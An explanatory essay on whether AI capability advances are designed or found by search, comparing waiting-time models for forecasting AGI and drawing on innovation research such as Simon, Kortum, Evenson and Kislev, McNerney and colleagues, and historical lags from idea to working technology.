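# Is AI progress designed or found by search, and how long do its advances take?

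## What is the difference between designing a technology and searching for it?

A technology can be designed or found by search. A bridge engineer knows what load the bridge must carry and can calculate before construction that it will stand. A drug company may know just as precisely what it wants, such as a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, but have no way to work out which compound will do it. Its chemists therefore test thousands and keep the few that work. The engineer can list the remaining jobs and set an opening date, while the chemists can predict how many compounds they will test this month but not whether one of them will be the drug.

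Much of the disagreement about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is over whether its advances are designed or found by search. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, though forecasters define it differently. Progress toward AGI involves capability advances. A capability advance happens when an AI system becomes able to do a kind of task that no earlier system could do. Researchers can pursue one with more time, people or compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). How soon the advance arrives depends on what that effort accomplishes. Each year of effort completes part of a list of tasks if the work is like building a bridge, but if it is like screening compounds, each year allows more attempts, all of which may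 fail.

Two questions separate design from search. The first is whether anyone has specified the goal precisely enough to recognise success. The second is whether anyone can tell from theory, before trying, which path will reach it. People usually treat these as one question, but either answer can be yes while the other is no, so there are four cases.

| | Theory identifies the path | Theory does not identify the path |
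|---|---|---|
| **Goal specified** | Design: a bridge | Directed search: screening compounds for a drug |
| **Goal not specified** | Exploration guided by theory: a chemist makes new compounds by well-understood reactions and looks for uses afterwards | Undirected search: musicians play around in a studio until something new turns up |

The design model of AI progress places advances in the top left cell, where researchers know the goal, have a theory of what should work and can list what remains to be done. The search model places them in the right-hand column, where people find an advance by trying candidates whose success they cannot predict. A simple contrast between design and search hides directed search, which looks like engineering from outside because it has a target, a budget and often a deadline. Researchers still cannot predict how many candidates will fail before one works. In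 undirected search, they have neither a theory nor a fixed goal to guide what they try next.

### Simon, Campbell and Vincenti

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, used the word "design" far more broadly. *Herbert Simon* (Solving for Pattern, 2013) recalls that, for him, anyone who works out how to turn an existing situation into a preferred one is designing. By that standard the chemists are designers too. Simon treated design as problem solving, and problem solving as movement through a space of possible states. *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (Dorst, 2006) lists the conditions Simon set for a "well-structured" problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution. The solver must be able to represent the start, the goal, the states in between and the moves between them, and must have an accurate account of what each move does in the real world.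 All of this must take a practical amount of calculation.

The test corresponds to the question about the goal, and most of the other conditions correspond to the question about the path. Bridge design comes close to meeting every condition, while drug screening meets the first but not the one that requires knowing what each move does. Simon thought most real problems start out ill-structured. In his example, an architect's client specifies only part of what the house should be, and the architect fills in the rest from memory and experience until the problem is solvable.

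Simon also wrote about early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. In a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial*, his book on design, reproduced in Matuschak's notes, he says their designers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of the first versions had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were badly wrong. Although these engineers had a clear goal, they were still doing directed search.

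In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by "blind variation and selective retention": a thinker produces many variations, tests them and keeps those that work. A variation is blind to the extent that the thinker does not know beforehand how useful it will be. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, stresses that Campbell never required the variations to be random, and admits to having spread that misreading himself.

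Simonton puts this into numbers. Each idea has a probability *p* of coming to mind at the outset, a final usefulness *u*, and a value *v* for how well the thinker knew that usefulness in advance, all between 0 and 1. Two quantities follow:

sightedness: *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

creativity: *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

A mathematician who puts three coefficients into the quadratic formula has *p*, *u* and *v* all at 1, so the step is perfectly sighted and not creative. Thomas Edison had several exact specifications for a lamp filament, and the materials he tested often failed one of them, such as durability. In Simonton's worked example of an informed hunch, *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, which gives a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of only 0.045. These values describe one person's state of mind and seem hard to measure across a whole research field. But *v* is still helpful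 because it makes the question about the path a matter of degree. A bridge has a *v* near 1, a compound taken off the shelf has one near 0, and most research lies somewhere between.

Whether a technology has to be searched for or can be designed also changes over time, because successful search produces the knowledge that design needs. Once people have confirmed that something works, the next person can simply apply it. The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied Campbell's model to engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), using case studies from aviation. McCarty (2003) explains in *the blind man's knowing* that Vincenti, like Campbell, used "blind" to mean exploratory work that is not random but is done with inadequate guidance. Vincenti's later study of retractable landing gear covers both the history of the device and the history of its absence, according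 to AcaWiki's summary, *The retractable airplane landing gear and the Northrop "anomaly"*.

The bridge builder can calculate because other people first tested the theory behind the calculation. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how research engineers combine experiment and theory to find out how well a theory will serve designers.

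Brey (2008) asks whether three evolutionary theories of technology make it the product of a blind process rather than of people with purposes. On Simonton's definition, technology can be both, since a person can pursue a purpose with determination and still have no idea which attempt will achieve it.

### Whether a goal helps the searcher

Edison knew what he was looking for. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that having a specific goal is misleading when the achievement is ambitious enough. The steps that lead to a distant achievement often do not resemble it, so a searcher who favors steps that look like the goal will discard the ones that lead there.

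Lehman and Stanley's best-known evidence comes from simulated robots in mazes. A program produces many robot controllers, varies them and keeps some for the next round. The ordinary version keeps those whose robots finish nearest the exit. In a "deceptive" maze, where heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end, this rewards robots for getting stuck. Novelty search instead keeps the controllers whose behaviour differs most from anything seen before, however far their robots finish from the exit. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search did significantly better in these mazes.

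That paper also reports that when a person helped to choose the promising controllers and novelty search did the rest, the combination outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. This complicates the lesson, because some guidance helped a great deal even though measured distance to the exit had been bad guidance. In *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020), a score that mixed novelty with the objective found better solutions faster at first, but a simple genetic algorithm (a program that mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the fittest) beat it over ten rounds, a very short run that proves little. The paper sensibly suggests using novelty to find a promising region and the objective to refine the candidates found there.

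In the maze experiments, somebody still checks whether a robot has reached the exit. The goal is a poor guide to the next step there, but it remains the measure of success. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) makes a similar point against one of Stanley and Lehman's own examples, Elvis Presley's signature sound, which they say arose from playing around in the studio with no objective. The paper argues that Elvis and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song.

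The reply is fair, but it doesn't refute a weaker version of the claim. A goal as loose as "a good song" hardly helps a band decide what to play next. "Build AGI" may be closer to that than to "carry forty tonnes across this river", though "raise the score on this test" is quite specific.

### The objection from design theory

Some design theorists reject the assumption that designers start with a set of candidates to choose from. Dorst retells Armand Hatchuel's example of a group of friends who meet on a Saturday night. If they want to see a good film, they can choose from a list, but if they want to have a party, they have to imagine it, find ways of learning what would work, and agree on how to decide. Hatchuel counts only the party as design. In Dorst's own research with Nigel Cross, designers seemed to develop the problem and the solution together, so an observer could not identify a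 fixed "design problem" at any stage. Dorst also objects to Simon's reasoning, arguing that even if the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems is blurred, it does not follow that people solve both in the same way.

There is a formal version in Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*. Take a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

maximise *z* · *x*, subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0

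Here *x* is a list of quantities to choose, *z* gives the profit per unit of each, and *A* and *b* set the limits. Before the search begins, we know that the best *x* will be a list of numbers of a certain length, but not which numbers. However long the program runs, it will never add a new kind of quantity to the list. For Kazakçı, design jointly develops the definition of *what* the object is and the method for *how* to make it. The definition can come centuries before the method. Leonardo da Vinci imagined a human-powered flying machine long before a group of NASA researchers and MIT engineers built a working one, the Daedalus.

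Part of the disagreement is about what Simon meant. Korhonen defends him in *Theories of design*, arguing that his theory never depended on fixed goals and that his critics attack a caricature of it. *Design Without Final Goals* similarly argues that Simon wanted designers to adopt unintended results as new goals.

The other part matters for forecasting, because where nobody has yet defined the kind of object, the design model has no list of tasks to schedule and the search model has no settled stock of candidates to draw on. Gabora (2013) makes a related point against Campbell. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standard for judging the next, so the sketches do not compete on equal terms. Presumably the same is true of a research group that learns from a failed experiment. Formulas for waiting times usually treat attempts as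 alike and countable, so this is one reason to be cautious about their results. The objection is weaker for a capability advance that someone can state as a test, such as translating a language no earlier system could translate, and stronger for AGI, whose definition is disputed.

### Three kinds of search in AI

People use the word "search" for three different activities in AI, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

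The most familiar kind of search in AI is training. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program measures the network's error on examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. Nobody writes the weights by hand, which is why some people describe modern AI systems as discovered rather than engineered. That description is reasonable for the weights. But developers choose the amount of data and compute beforehand, so they can usually estimate how long a run will take, and a project that depends on this kind of search can still keep to its schedule.

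Researchers also search for methods. They try different ways of arranging a network, preparing its data or measuring its error, and they may need several training runs to learn whether a single idea helps.

In the third activity, a program does part of that work by generating candidate algorithms, testing them and keeping the best. Kazakçı mentions an early, related use of genetic algorithms, which recovered physical laws from motion-tracking data on devices such as a double pendulum. Those candidates were formulas, but a program can vary and test code in much the same way.

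How long research takes depends on how many ideas must fail before one succeeds, and on how fast people or programs can try them. The search for methods and the search for algorithms affect both factors directly. Training affects research time indirectly, by setting the time and cost of one attempt. Attempts are harder to count when developers train a familiar kind of model with more compute and a new ability appears. The whole run is then one attempt, and the method being tested is making the model bigger. The program's individual adjustments to the weights still do not count as separate attempts.

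### Science, engineering or neither

AI researchers have a similar argument about whether their field is a science. Some say it used to be, because early researchers were trying to work out a theory of cognition. Today's researchers, they say, train enormous networks on enormous datasets and often cannot explain or predict what a particular system will do. On this view, AI today is neither a science nor a mature engineering discipline, and is more like ancient medicine than modern chemistry.

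Others find it strange to call a field less scientific just when it has working systems to study. Aerodynamics remained a science after people started building aeroplanes, and a definition of science that requires elegant theory would also exclude much of chemistry.

A third group accepts the term "engineering", arguing that inventors often build things before scientists can explain them. Steam engines, for example, pumped water for more than a century before anyone founded thermodynamics. On this account, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, advances because researchers agree on a measurable target and then try many things to see what improves the score, so this kind of engineering is a directed search.

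Calling the work engineering or science therefore settles less than the disputants suppose. Engineering does not have to start from a finished theory. *Where Schön and Simon agree* (2022) argues that Simon and Donald Schön, a critic of his who studied how professionals think in practice, agreed at least that design has a rationality of its own, distinct from the scientific pursuit of universal truth. Scientists don't always have a theory to guide them either. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) lists finding laws in data, both with and without a theory, among their ordinary tasks.

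To forecast progress, it helps to know how much researchers can predict before they try something. In deep learning, they can often predict very little. The one large exception is that errors fall fairly regularly as models get bigger and train on more data, so a developer can estimate a model's error before paying for the training run. It is much harder to predict which new tasks the model will be able to do.

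## What waiting time does each model predict?

Suppose researchers set out to build a device that nobody has built before, and they expect it to take about fifty years. Both the design model and the search model can give that estimate. The models differ in how far off the estimate could be, and even more in what people should conclude if the device still doesn't exist after thirty years.

### Three versions of a fifty-year wait

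Under the design model, researchers can list the work required. Suppose it consists of ten tasks that must be done in order, each taking five years on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of two years. The whole project then takes 50 years on average. If the tasks' durations are independent, quick tasks partly offset slow ones, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √10, or about 6.3 years, rather than 2 × 10, or 20 years. About nine in ten such projects would take between 40 and 60 years.

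In the simplest search model, each year of work is one trial with a 2% chance of success, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of no success in *n* years is 0.98ⁿ. The average wait is 1/0.02, again 50 years, but half of searches end within about 34 years. The average is higher because a minority of searches take very long.

But people rarely know the yearly chance. A drug company with records of thousands of earlier screens may have a fair estimate, but a field attempting something new does not. A third model therefore starts from a guess and revises it as trials fail. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a version that Tom Davidson used to forecast AGI. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, 1/*X*, and then decides how firmly to hold it by imagining earlier trials, including "virtual successes" that count along with the real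 evidence. With one virtual success and *X* = 50, the forecaster reasons as if fifty trials had already taken place and one had worked. Each real failure adds a trial to the count, so the chance drops from 1/50 to 1/51, then to 1/52.

To get the chance of *n* failures in a row, multiply the chances of failing each time:

(*X* − 1)/*X* × *X*/(*X* + 1) × … × (*X* + *n* − 2)/(*X* + *n* − 1) = (*X* − 1)/(*X* − 1 + *n*)

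The result is short because each denominator cancels with the next numerator. For *X* = 50, it equals one half when *n* is 49, so the median wait is 49 years.

Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula that assumes one imagined success and one imagined failure. It greatly overestimates the chance of solving hard problems quickly. Epoch AI points out that at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years.

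| | Design | Search, known 2% chance | Search, unknown chance (*X* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 50 years | 50 years | No finite average |
| Median wait | 50 years | 34 years | 49 years |
| 90% range | 40 to 60 years | 3 to 148 years | 3 to 931 years |
| Success within 10 years | Almost impossible | 18% | 17% |
| Success within 100 years | Almost certain | 87% | 67% |

The two search models make nearly the same predictions for the first decade, but their predictions differ more after that. In the unknown-chance search, the forecaster can't rule out that the true yearly chance is very small. Including such small chances makes the average wait infinite, so only the median and the range are useful.

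### Thirty years without success

Suppose thirty years pass with no device. If the designers have finished six of their ten tasks on schedule, the remaining four should take about 20 years, with a 90% range of 13 to 27. They learn almost nothing from not having the device yet, since fewer than one such project in a thousand would have finished by now. The useful evidence is the number of tasks they have finished. If they had finished only four in those thirty years, each would have taken an average of seven and a half years instead of five, and the remaining six would take another 45 years at the same pace.

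For the search with a known 2% chance of success each year, the average remaining wait is still 50 years. The searchers have learned nothing about the future from their failures, just as a gambler learns nothing about the next throw from a run of losses with dice known to be fair.

When the yearly chance of success is unknown, thirty years of failure are evidence that the problem is hard. The forecaster's estimate of the chance for the following year has fallen to 1/80, and the median remaining wait has risen from 49 years to 79. The median date of success has therefore moved from year 49 of the project to year 109, an average of two years later for each year of failure.

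How far the estimate moves depends on the number of virtual successes. With ten, the forecaster starts from an imagined record of ten successes in 500 trials, or 1/50, and thirty failures lower this only to ten in 530, or 1/53. As the number of virtual successes grows, the unknown-chance search becomes more like the known-chance one. Anyone who says that thirty years of failure prove nothing is therefore claiming to have known the odds rather well from the beginning.

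The forecaster must also decide when to start counting trials. Centuries in which nobody seriously tried to build a device are weak evidence of how hard it is to build, so the count should start roughly when serious work began. That date is often debatable, and choosing an earlier one lengthens the predicted wait.

### Twice the effort

A second team working independently of the first would roughly halve the average wait. If each team has a 2% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, and the average wait falls to about 25 years. In the unknown-chance search, the median wait also halves, though the forecaster grows pessimistic twice as fast because two trials fail each year instead of one. A second team shortens the wait much less if both teams start with the same obvious candidates or share a mistaken assumption.

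Extra people cannot shorten the design project if its ten tasks must be done in sequence and no single task goes faster with more people. If managers could instead split the work into two separate chains of five tasks, each chain would take 25 years on average. The project would finish only when the slower chain did, which would take about 27.5 years on average. Extra staff cannot make a project shorter than its longest chain of dependent tasks, which engineers call the critical path.

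Doubling the staff also doesn't necessarily double the number of trials. In one definition that Epoch AI describes, a trial is a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date. Doubling that total gives about 70 trials, whether it starts at a hundred researcher-years or a million, so a field that keeps the same staff gets fewer trials every year. A similar rule appears when researchers are looking for improvements instead of a single success.

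### Why improvements get harder to find

Much research aims to beat the best result so far. Suppose each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution of possible results. After *n* draws, the next one sets a record only if it is the best of the *n* + 1. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). This holds for any smooth distribution, and *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) relies on it.

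The expected number of records in *n* draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is about the natural logarithm of *n* plus 0.58. A hundred trials produce about five records, a thousand produce seven and a half, and ten thousand produce just under ten. Each tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3 records, so researchers must increase the number of trials exponentially to keep finding improvements at a steady rate.

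This is another form of the unknown-chance search. If researchers have made 49 draws, the chance that their best result is still the record after another *n* draws is 49/(49 + *n*), the same formula as for *X* = 50. Each draw that falls short suggests that the record is high, much as each failed year suggests that the yearly chance of success is low.

In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, the economists Evenson and Kislev (1976) found the pattern at the sugarcane breeding station in Barbados. Breeders there had learned to make cane reproduce sexually and were selecting the best seedlings from random crosses. The station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for their traits. That programme produced fourteen commercially important varieties in a decade.

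The first five of these varieties took about 1,800 tested seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each, while the old programme, still running at the same station, needed about 13,000 per success. With only fourteen varieties, the rise from 1,800 to 2,700 could be luck, but the gap between the two programmes is harder to explain that way.

Evenson and Kislev concluded that applied research draws from a distribution while basic research changes the distribution. In their main example, every result lies above a floor *θ*, which stands for the state of basic knowledge. Let *b* be the average distance of a result above that floor, and *y* the level of the technology already in use. The expected gain from one more trial is then

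*b* × e^(−(*y* − *θ*)/*b*)

Each time the technology in use improves by *b*, the expected gain from a trial falls to about 37% of its previous value. Eventually a trial costs more than its expected gain, and the search stops. It can start again if trials become cheaper, or if basic research increases the minimum or spread of results or opens a new distribution to search.

If basic research raises the floor at a steady rate and the number of trials per year stays the same, the technology in use eventually improves at that rate too. Suppose *b* = 1 and the floor rises by 0.1 a year. The technology then settles about 2.3 units above the floor with one trial a year and about 3.0 units above it with two, but it improves by 0.1 a year in both cases. A second team that halved the wait for a single success would therefore produce a one-time gain here without changing the long-run pace.

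Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied the model to the Green Revolution, the spread of modern crop varieties through developing countries. They compared the Green Revolution with hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches called the "invention of a method of invention". Breeders in each region still had to do their own search for varieties that suited local conditions.

### Kortum's explanation of flat patenting

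The same reasoning may apply to whole economies. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. If inventors patent only ideas that are better than all earlier ones, the number of patents each year is proportional to that year's research divided by all past research. When research grows at a constant percentage rate, that ratio approaches a constant, and so does the number of patents per year.

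Productivity also depends on how large each improvement is. Kortum showed that steady growth requires the quality of ideas to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea exceeds quality *q* is *q*^(−1/*λ*). A larger *λ* means that very good ideas are less rare. With this distribution alone, each record beats the previous one by the same percentage on average, however advanced the technology already is. It follows that

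productivity growth = *λ* × growth rate of the research stock

where the research stock is all research done so far. A sixfold rise in forty years is about 4.5% a year. Statistical estimates of *λ* are generally below 0.1, which would put the contribution to productivity growth below half a percentage point a year. Kortum calculated that, with parameters of this size, industrial research would explain only 10 to 20% of the productivity growth actually observed.

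Another possible explanation is that inventors patented a smaller share of what they invented. An earlier analysis by Kortum concluded that this was part of the explanation, although evidence from research managers did not support it. He also chose the Pareto distribution because it yields steady growth, so the model's agreement with steady growth is not independent evidence for it. The record-breaking argument for patents doesn't depend on that choice, but it assumes that the pool of undiscovered ideas stays the same, whereas the Barbados breeders made their largest gain by changing the pool.

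### How connected parts slow the search

Nothing so far explains why some technologies improve much faster than others. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) propose that the difference comes from how strongly a technology's parts depend on one another. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

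In each trial, the model picks a component at random. Changing that component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it, so the model draws new random costs for all of them and keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

With a single component, each trial draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one draw in ten is lower, and a lower draw halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.01, only one draw in a hundred is lower. Improvements stay the same size in percentage terms but take longer and longer to find, and after *t* trials the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*).

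Now let each change affect *d* components, including the one that the researchers picked. All *d* new costs have to be low together, so each halving of the total makes a successful draw about 2^*d* times rarer. McNerney and colleagues add a number *γ* for how hard it is to improve a single component, and obtain

d*c*/d*t* ≈ −*K* × *c*^(*γd* + 1)

where *c* is the total cost, *t* the number of trials and *K* a constant. In the long run, cost then falls in proportion to *t*^(−1/(*γd*)). This is a power law, meaning that each doubling of trials lowers cost by the same percentage. With *γ* = 1 and no interactions (*d* = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many trials as the field has already made. For *d* = 3 it takes eight times as many, and for *d* = 10 about a thousand times as many. The total number of components doesn't affect this rate, though a technology with more of them takes longer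 to settle into it.

When *d* = 3, each doubling of trials cuts the cost by about 20%. Studies of manufacturing often find a 20% fall in unit cost for each doubling of total production. This match supports the model only weakly, because nobody can measure *γ* separately and other values of *γ* would give other percentages.

In real technologies, some components have more connections than others. A component can become cheaper when researchers change it directly or change another component that affects it, and in the long run only the easiest of these routes matters. The component whose easiest route involves the most connections becomes the bottleneck for the whole technology.

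If several components are equally bad bottlenecks, their fluctuations average out and the total cost falls smoothly. If one is much worse than the rest, the cost hardly moves for long periods and then drops suddenly. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design, and saw both patterns. Long stagnation followed by sudden progress can therefore occur without any change in the research method.

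The model assumes that researchers make every trial at random and learn nothing from the last one. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. They also note that nobody records the number of trials behind a technology, so any test of the model must use a stand-in such as production, research spending or time.

### What patents and performance records show

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the link between interactions and progress in 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65% a year. They had no direct count of interactions, so they took the hundred most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that inventors tend to use when one part causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". If the theory is right,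 improvement rates should rise with the inverse of this count. The correlation was 0.56, and chance alone would produce one that strong about twice in a thousand tries.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in improvement rates. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016), the preprint of the same study, reports that aircraft patents used the words most often and CT scanner patents least often. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in twenty random selections of fourteen technologies. These selections show that no single technology drives the result, but they overlap too heavily to count as twenty separate confirmations.

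The study supports the claim that interactions between parts slow progress. It provides much less evidence about whether engineers search at random, because careful designers would also lose time reconciling parts that interfere with one another. It therefore doesn't distinguish between the design and search models.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that, in long-run data, more than 30 technologies improved at a roughly constant percentage rate per year, with random fluctuations. The paper also uses patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies, most of which nobody has measured directly. These estimates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and most of the fastest-improving technologies were kinds of software.

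A constant yearly rate of improvement fits the power law if the number of trials grows exponentially. For example, if trials increase by 10% a year and *γd* is 3, costs fall by a little over 3% a year. But Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that found steady exponential improvement even in technologies where the number of patents had not grown exponentially. If patents are a fair measure of effort, a fixed pool of possibilities can't fully explain the improvement.

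*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) models inventors who combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. If each idea is paired with one other per time step and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea, the stock of ideas grows by about 12% per step. All technologies draw on this stock, but those whose parts interact more improve more slowly.

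This produces exponential improvement, but under generous assumptions. The model lets every idea in the stock take part in one pairing per step, so the number of pairings that people try also grows exponentially. It also requires science to keep supplying basic ideas. Whether a field with constant staff could keep up this pace depends on how much effort it takes to try each combination, which the patent data don't show.

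### When several finds are all necessary

Few technologies are purely designed or purely found, and combining the models changes their predictions. Suppose a device requires ten discoveries, made one after another, each with a 20% chance of arriving in any year. Each discovery takes five years on average, so the expected total is again fifty years, with a 90% range of roughly 30 to 75. Good and bad luck average out over the ten steps, so the whole looks rather like a design project with a loose schedule, even though every step is a search.

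A single hard search can make a project's finish date hard to predict, even when the rest of the work is well planned. Suppose a device requires nine routine tasks that will take about 45 years in total, while another team looks for a missing material with a 2% chance of success each year. There is a 40% chance that the engineers will finish before anyone finds the material, and they will then wait another 50 years on average. This raises the average for the whole project to about 65 years.

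The wait also depends heavily on whether a device needs all of several discoveries or any one of them. Suppose three independent searches start at once, each with a 2% chance of success per year. The average wait is about 17 years if any one success is enough, and about 91 years if the device needs all three.

Epoch AI mentions a version of Davidson's model of this second kind, in which success requires several independent tasks. The yearly chance of completing the device then starts close to zero and climbs as the pieces arrive, instead of staying constant. In the three-search example, the chance of having everything within ten years is about 0.6%, compared with 18% for a single search. The chance of still having no device after thirty years is 91%, so a forecaster should not conclude from that delay alone that any of the three searches is especially hard.

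Someone who knows which pieces have been found can predict the remaining wait better than someone who knows only that the device doesn't exist yet. But the number of pieces found can be a misleading guide to how much time is left. If a field has made two of the three discoveries it needs, and the search for the third has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the average wait for the third is still fifty years, the same as on the first day.

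## How long did past technologies take from idea to working device, and what held them up?

How long the aeroplane took depends on which milestones are compared. George Cayley, an English landowner, published the idea of a fixed-wing flying machine in 1809. By the late 1880s, engines were light enough to lift one. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1903 and sold a machine to the US Army in 1909, but ships carried more passengers across the Atlantic than aircraft did until the late 1950s. A forecaster who uses one of these intervals for the aeroplane and a different one for the next technology will be averaging figures that aren't comparable.

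| Interval | What marks its end | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to possible | Every necessary part, material and finding exists | 1809 to the late 1880s |
| Possible to built | Somebody makes a device that works at all | Late 1880s to 1903 |
| Built to useful | The device works well enough for somebody to use it | 1903 to 1909 |
| Useful to widespread | Most people who could use it do | 1909 to the late 1950s |

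The concept-to-practice gap is the time between the first clear statement of an idea and a usable version of the technology. It covers the first three rows of the table, so for the aeroplane it was a century. A bottleneck is whatever kept people from building the device earlier. It may be a missing part, material or finding, or a lack of demand.

Historians can usually date the first working device from records. To date when it became possible, they have to judge what someone could have done but didn't, and when it became useful depends on the standard they choose. Leonardo da Vinci sketched an idea related to contact lenses in 1508. In 1888 Adolf Fick fitted glass lenses that people could wear for a couple of hours. By 1949 there were lenses that could be worn for up to sixteen hours a day, and soft lenses followed in the 1970s. Because each kind was better than the last, it is hard to name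 the year in which contact lenses became useful.

### From first device to widespread use

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between time scales. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though some take much longer (neural networks took about sixty). Hype can build much faster. Software typically takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, and hardware takes longer. The technologies that reshaped the world's economy each needed over fifty years of deployment at scale.

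In 1987 Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by 2026 Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. Progress can look much faster from inside a laboratory, where Brooks says major refinements often arrive every six months or so once a method works. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls that one of his own contributions, now important for drones and farm robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

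Brooks chose these examples himself, and technologies sometimes spread quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays in the last days of 1895, and doctors were using them within weeks. Many physics laboratories already owned the necessary tubes, so nobody had to build a new industry first.

The steam engine had no such advantage. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses. Roots of Progress (2024) explains why. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone or a sawmill. The best way to power a factory with it was to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. The engine also burned so much coal that it paid only where fuel was cheap. James Watt and others made engines that turned a shaft smoothly and used less coal, but even Watt's engine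 was too heavy for a locomotive, which needed high-pressure steam.

Factories took more than fifty years to use steam engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a hundred to appear. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and tractors caught on only with the internal combustion engine. The number of horses rose at first, because railways brought more goods for them to haul to and from the station. The steam engine became useful at different times for different purposes because each new use had its own bottleneck, and engineers were still working on some of these long after the engine had spread through the mines.

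Most new devices start out even less useful than Newcomen's pump. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for the research group AI Impacts, collects examples. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a message the length of a couple of tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa argues that builders reach a milestone soonest by giving up every quality it doesn't require. For example, they can get a First World War bomber across an ocean by sacrificing its ability to carry bombs.

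Improvement often speeds up once a first version exists. Korzekwa reports that the maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the first laser, in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. A new device has many flaws that are easy to fix, and people learn faster when they have a working version to study. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since its performance rose smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa based these impressions on a few years of research and didn't test them statistically. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

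### Measured lags from science to products

Case histories tend to over-represent memorable delays. For a fairer sample, researchers can start from things they can count, such as papers, patents and products.

Ramberg (2017), in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to connect nearly 5 million US patents with 32 million journal articles. A patent could be linked to a paper directly, by citing it, or indirectly, through a chain of citations between papers. Of all papers with at least one citation, 80% were linked to a later patent in one of these ways. On average, about six years passed between a paper and an application for a patent that cited it directly. Indirect links typically formed within twenty years.

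Jones concluded that science pays off in "a couple of decades", not fifty or a hundred years. But a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper, and a patent is not yet a product. The method also misses some long lags because the patents in the sample end in 2015. A paper from 2005 can't show a lag of more than ten years, even if its most important use comes later.

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, found that academic research took roughly 20 years to affect the productivity of manufacturing industries, an effect that comes later than a working device. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for academic science that reached an industry through other industries. Adams inferred that search and gestation take far longer than the development periods measured in studies of research and development.

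In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield started with products instead. He took a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries and studied their new products and processes based on recent academic research. He counted research as recent if it came within fifteen years of the innovation, so the study excluded longer lags. He knew that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, thought fifteen years was too short, and said he had chosen it to be very conservative.

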